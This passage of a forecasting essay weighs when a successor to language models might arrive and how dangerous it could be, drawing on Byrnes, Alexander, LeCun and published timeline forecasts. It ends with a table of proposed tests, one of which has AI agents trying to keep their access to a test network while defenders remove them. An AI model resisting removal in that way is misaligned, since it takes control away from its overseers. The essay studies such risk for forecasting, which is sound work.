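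The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but Alexander expects a new idea to take less time. He says developers spent most of those five years scaling up, and the large data centers now exist, so a laboratory that believed in a new idea could quickly train a very large version of it.

He also thinks the wait will be shorter than the rule predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will soon contribute to the research. If progress went twice as fast for the whole decade, ten years would count as 20, and the chance would rise from 53 to 69 percent. Assuming a doubling has some support, since METR found that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one year. But that research mostly improves language models. If the objection is right that these models can't plan, they may be less useful as assistants in a search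 for something fundamentally different.

Part of Alexander's own account also suggests that the wait could be longer than nine years. He says that the large laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling language models still works. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try every existing proposal. But language models might never become dangerous agents and still keep getting better at writing software and answering questions. The laboratories would then have little reason to look elsewhere, and the search would depend on smaller groups such as AMI.

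### Byrnes expects little warning

Steven Byrnes bases a different forecast on his thinking about the brain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that the next paradigm will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", but adds that nobody knows. He replies to people who expect it later that the field went from having no large language models to GPT-4 in five years, and that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. For those who expect it sooner, his answer is that some important ideas stay undiscovered for decades even when many people would profit from them.

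If the probability is spread evenly over Byrnes's range, the chance within ten years is 25 percent, about half the figure from Alexander's rule. But Byrnes is much more pessimistic about what happens next, and when an interviewer pressed him for the probability of doom, he chose 90 percent. That number covers the whole future of AI, but it can serve as a rough estimate of the risk he sees in a new paradigm. If the objection is right, the risk is then 25% × 90%, or about 23 percent, which is higher than the example's 16 percent despite the later dates.

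Byrnes starts from the human cortex, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it changed little between our ancestors on the savanna and the people who built rockets. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers haven't found yet, and he expects three things to follow once they do.

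Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card could train a system with human-level abilities from scratch, using about a thousandth of the computing that went into the leading language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²², a fifth of the lower EU threshold for general-purpose models. At the processor price assumed earlier, that much computing would cost about $35,000. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could then afford to train such a system, so rules aimed at giant data centers would hardly help.

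Byrnes expects the last stage of research to be short. He estimates that it will take 0 to 30 person-years of work to go from a system that first seems impressive to one far beyond human ability. The scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes that language models get there, puts the figure in the millions. Byrnes argues that language models got a head start from imitation, which a system that has to work everything out for itself won't get. He therefore thinks most of the difficult research will be over by the time such a system can do anything that language models can't.

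**There will be almost no warning.** Byrnes expects the transition to take between zero and two years, and a single training run might complete it. He doubts that anyone would sell the system first, because its developers could make better use of their time by improving it.

If Byrnes is right about this, the weak results from today's world-model programs should hardly change a forecast of when a dangerous planner will arrive. A robot arm that needs almost five minutes of computation to move a cup would normally be good evidence that such a planner is far away, but Byrnes's claim implies that the arm would perform about equally badly whether the successor was three years away or 20.

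The case against a sudden jump is fairly strong. Ryan Greenblatt's point that weaker versions would come before the dangerous ones applies here too. He also appears to have written a comment under the post predicting that somebody would run an early, inefficient version in a large data center and automate much of AI research with it more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence. He pointed out that the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but researchers needed many years to get it to work this well.

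Byrnes says that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little to go far beyond it. Greenblatt answers that going from skilled to strongly superhuman probably took 30 to 300 times as much computing power, and that Go programs in general spent years between the levels of ordinary and top players.

Another commenter added that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful by itself. If there are 20 such parts, researchers might find a few, build a mediocre AGI and then need a long time to find the rest. Byrnes replied that a system with only some of the parts wouldn't seem impressive, because language models have already raised the standard. This is a good reason to expect little publicity for early versions, but specialists who were looking for them could still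 notice them and be warned.

### Is there any reason to expect a successor within a decade?

One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* thought Byrnes's position should be a relief. The reader argued that so many people expect AGI soon only because language models have succeeded, so anyone who thinks these models will fail has "no compelling reason" to expect something much better within five or ten years. Neuroscience is an old field, and it still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one.

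This is a fair criticism of anyone who rejects language models but keeps the short timelines they inspired. A reply in the same thread relied on the price of computing. A human brain performs very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. In 2025 a training run of that size cost about $200,000, and the commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Researchers can therefore afford many experiments at this scale for the first time.

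The reader asked why a single lifetime was the right comparison, since evolution used vastly more computation to design the brain. The commenter agreed to give some weight to both comparisons. If progress with current methods stalled, he would put the chance of AGI in the next decade at about 20 percent, and he didn't think the argument could support more than about 25 percent.

With 20 percent instead of 53, the risk if the objection is right falls to 6 percent. The total risk is then about 20 percent before the incidents and 27 percent after them. The difference is larger for the confident skeptic, whose total falls from 17 to 8 percent. Both figures are still well above the 3 percent he gets by ignoring successors.

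Byrnes used to say that language models would plateau, but in his early 2026 interview with Liron he dropped the word because it suggests that they stop improving in every way. He admitted that he would have guessed too low if forced to predict how capable they would become. He still expects a new paradigm to go from obscurity to superintelligence in a year or two, or less.

His remaining claim is that language models can't keep building new ideas on top of new ideas. He imagines sealing millions of them in a box for thousands of years with no new training data. Humans invented language, science and a global economy without training data from outside, and he doesn't think the models would do the same.

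This claim is narrower than the missing-world-model objection. When Liron asked whether a system with that limitation could still take over the world, Byrnes leaned toward no but then said he didn't know. Someone can therefore agree with him about the limits of language models without thinking it likely that they are harmless.

### LeCun's dates and other forecasts

LeCun has been vague about when his own approach will succeed. In February 2026, he said that human-level AI was still years away and that no robot could yet do what a cat can do, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

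LeCun was a little more specific in June. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) quotes him as saying "it's not going to happen next year", in reply to talk of data centers full of AI geniuses. But he also had "good hopes" for AMI's approach and said it might lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". These remarks rule out little beyond 2027. Neither they nor the billion dollars that investors gave LeCun to build a successor support setting the risk from one at zero for the next ten years.

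Forecasters who extrapolate from language models have mostly shortened their timelines. In August, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), in which its forecasts were slightly shorter and its members were somewhat more confident because they had better evidence. One milestone they forecast is an "Automated Coder", defined as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

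That milestone could arrive even if LeCun is right, since he accepts that language models are good at programming, so its date can't be used as the date for dangerous agency. The original version of the group's model also relied on METR's time horizons, which are measured on language-model agents. The model's results are most useful for estimating the risk if the objection is wrong.

*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), a review by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, is more cautious. It examines seven pieces of evidence that AGI will arrive sooner and finds them less decisive than they first appear, because models still struggle with complicated tasks in the real world. Researchers have tested this by putting AI managers in charge of simulated vending machines, live events, and a real shop and café with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. 80,000 Hours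 considers the gap between AI performance on clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. These tasks need few new ideas, and a computer can easily check the results. For the same kind of task, it predicts that AI systems will reach 90 percent reliability only on those that would take a person hours or days.

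A forecaster who borrows a published number should check whether it already accounts for the objection. Suppose an expert believes the objection with 40 percent confidence, does the calculation above and publishes a total of 24 percent. A reader with the same confidence in the objection might mistake that total for the risk from language models and reduce it by another 40 percent, to about 14 percent, which would count the objection twice. Forecasters often don't publish how much of the risk comes from each branch, so it is better to ask them than to guess.

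### Results that would change the estimate

The table lists results that researchers could obtain within a few years. Some of the tests follow from claims by Byrnes, LeCun and Redwood Research, but the thresholds are suggestions. The thresholds are most useful if both sides agree to them before anyone has the results.

| Test | Would raise the estimate | Would lower the estimate | Input affected |
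|---|---|---|---|
| A language-model agent predicts the results of its commands on software written after its training, without trying them first | At least 95% correct | Below 80%, with at least 95% on familiar software | Belief in the objection |
| An agent uses a complex programming language that one person has developed privately for a year | Solves as many new problems as the inventor | Solves fewer than half as many at the end of 2028 | Belief in the objection |
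| 90% time horizon on software tasks with automatic checks | A month of human work by the end of 2027 | Less than a day at the end of 2028 | Both the belief and the risk if it is wrong |
| An agent manages a real shop with human staff | Six profitable months without a rescue | No agent lasts a month by the end of 2028 | Both the belief and the risk if it is wrong |
| Agents try to keep their access to a test network while defenders remove them | Still there after a week | Gone within a day in 20 out of 20 trials | Risk if the objection is wrong |
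| A robot that plans with a learned world model tries ten obstacle courses that a cat can finish, in unfamiliar homes | Finishes nine | Finishes fewer than three at the end of 2030 | Chance of a new paradigm |
| A strong planner searches for plans that score well on a learned measure of kindness, and people judge the top 100 | People reject more than half | People approve at least 95 | Chance that a new paradigm proves dangerous |

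The threshold in the first row is 95 percent because useful plans have many steps. If errors are independent, an agent that predicts each step with 95 percent accuracy gets ten steps in a row right 60 percent of the time. At 80 percent accuracy, it does so only 11 percent of the time. The test has to use unfamiliar software because LeCun expects predictions to fail there.

The programming test is based on a guess Byrnes made in his interview with Liron. He thought, though he wasn't completely sure, that a coding agent would be worse than he would at using an unusual language he had spent a year inventing and never put on the internet. The robot test makes LeCun's remark about cats measurable. If a language model did the robot's planning instead, success would count against the objection and would not be evidence for a new paradigm.

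No single row should move the total very far. Suppose language-model agents fail the prediction test, a result three times as likely if the objection is right as if it is wrong. The forecaster's probability that the objection is right rises from 14 to 33 percent, but her total falls only from 28 to 25 percent, because a successor might still be dangerous. A result that changed the risk from language models would move the total more. If agents held on to a test network for a week and she raised that risk from 30 to 45 percent, her total would rise from 28 to 41 percent.

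Time passing without a new paradigm is also evidence, though weak. If nobody has found one by 2031, 14 years will have passed since the transformer, and Alexander's rule will give a 42 percent chance of one in the following decade, instead of 53 percent. With the other inputs unchanged, that would lower the forecaster's total by only about half a percentage point.
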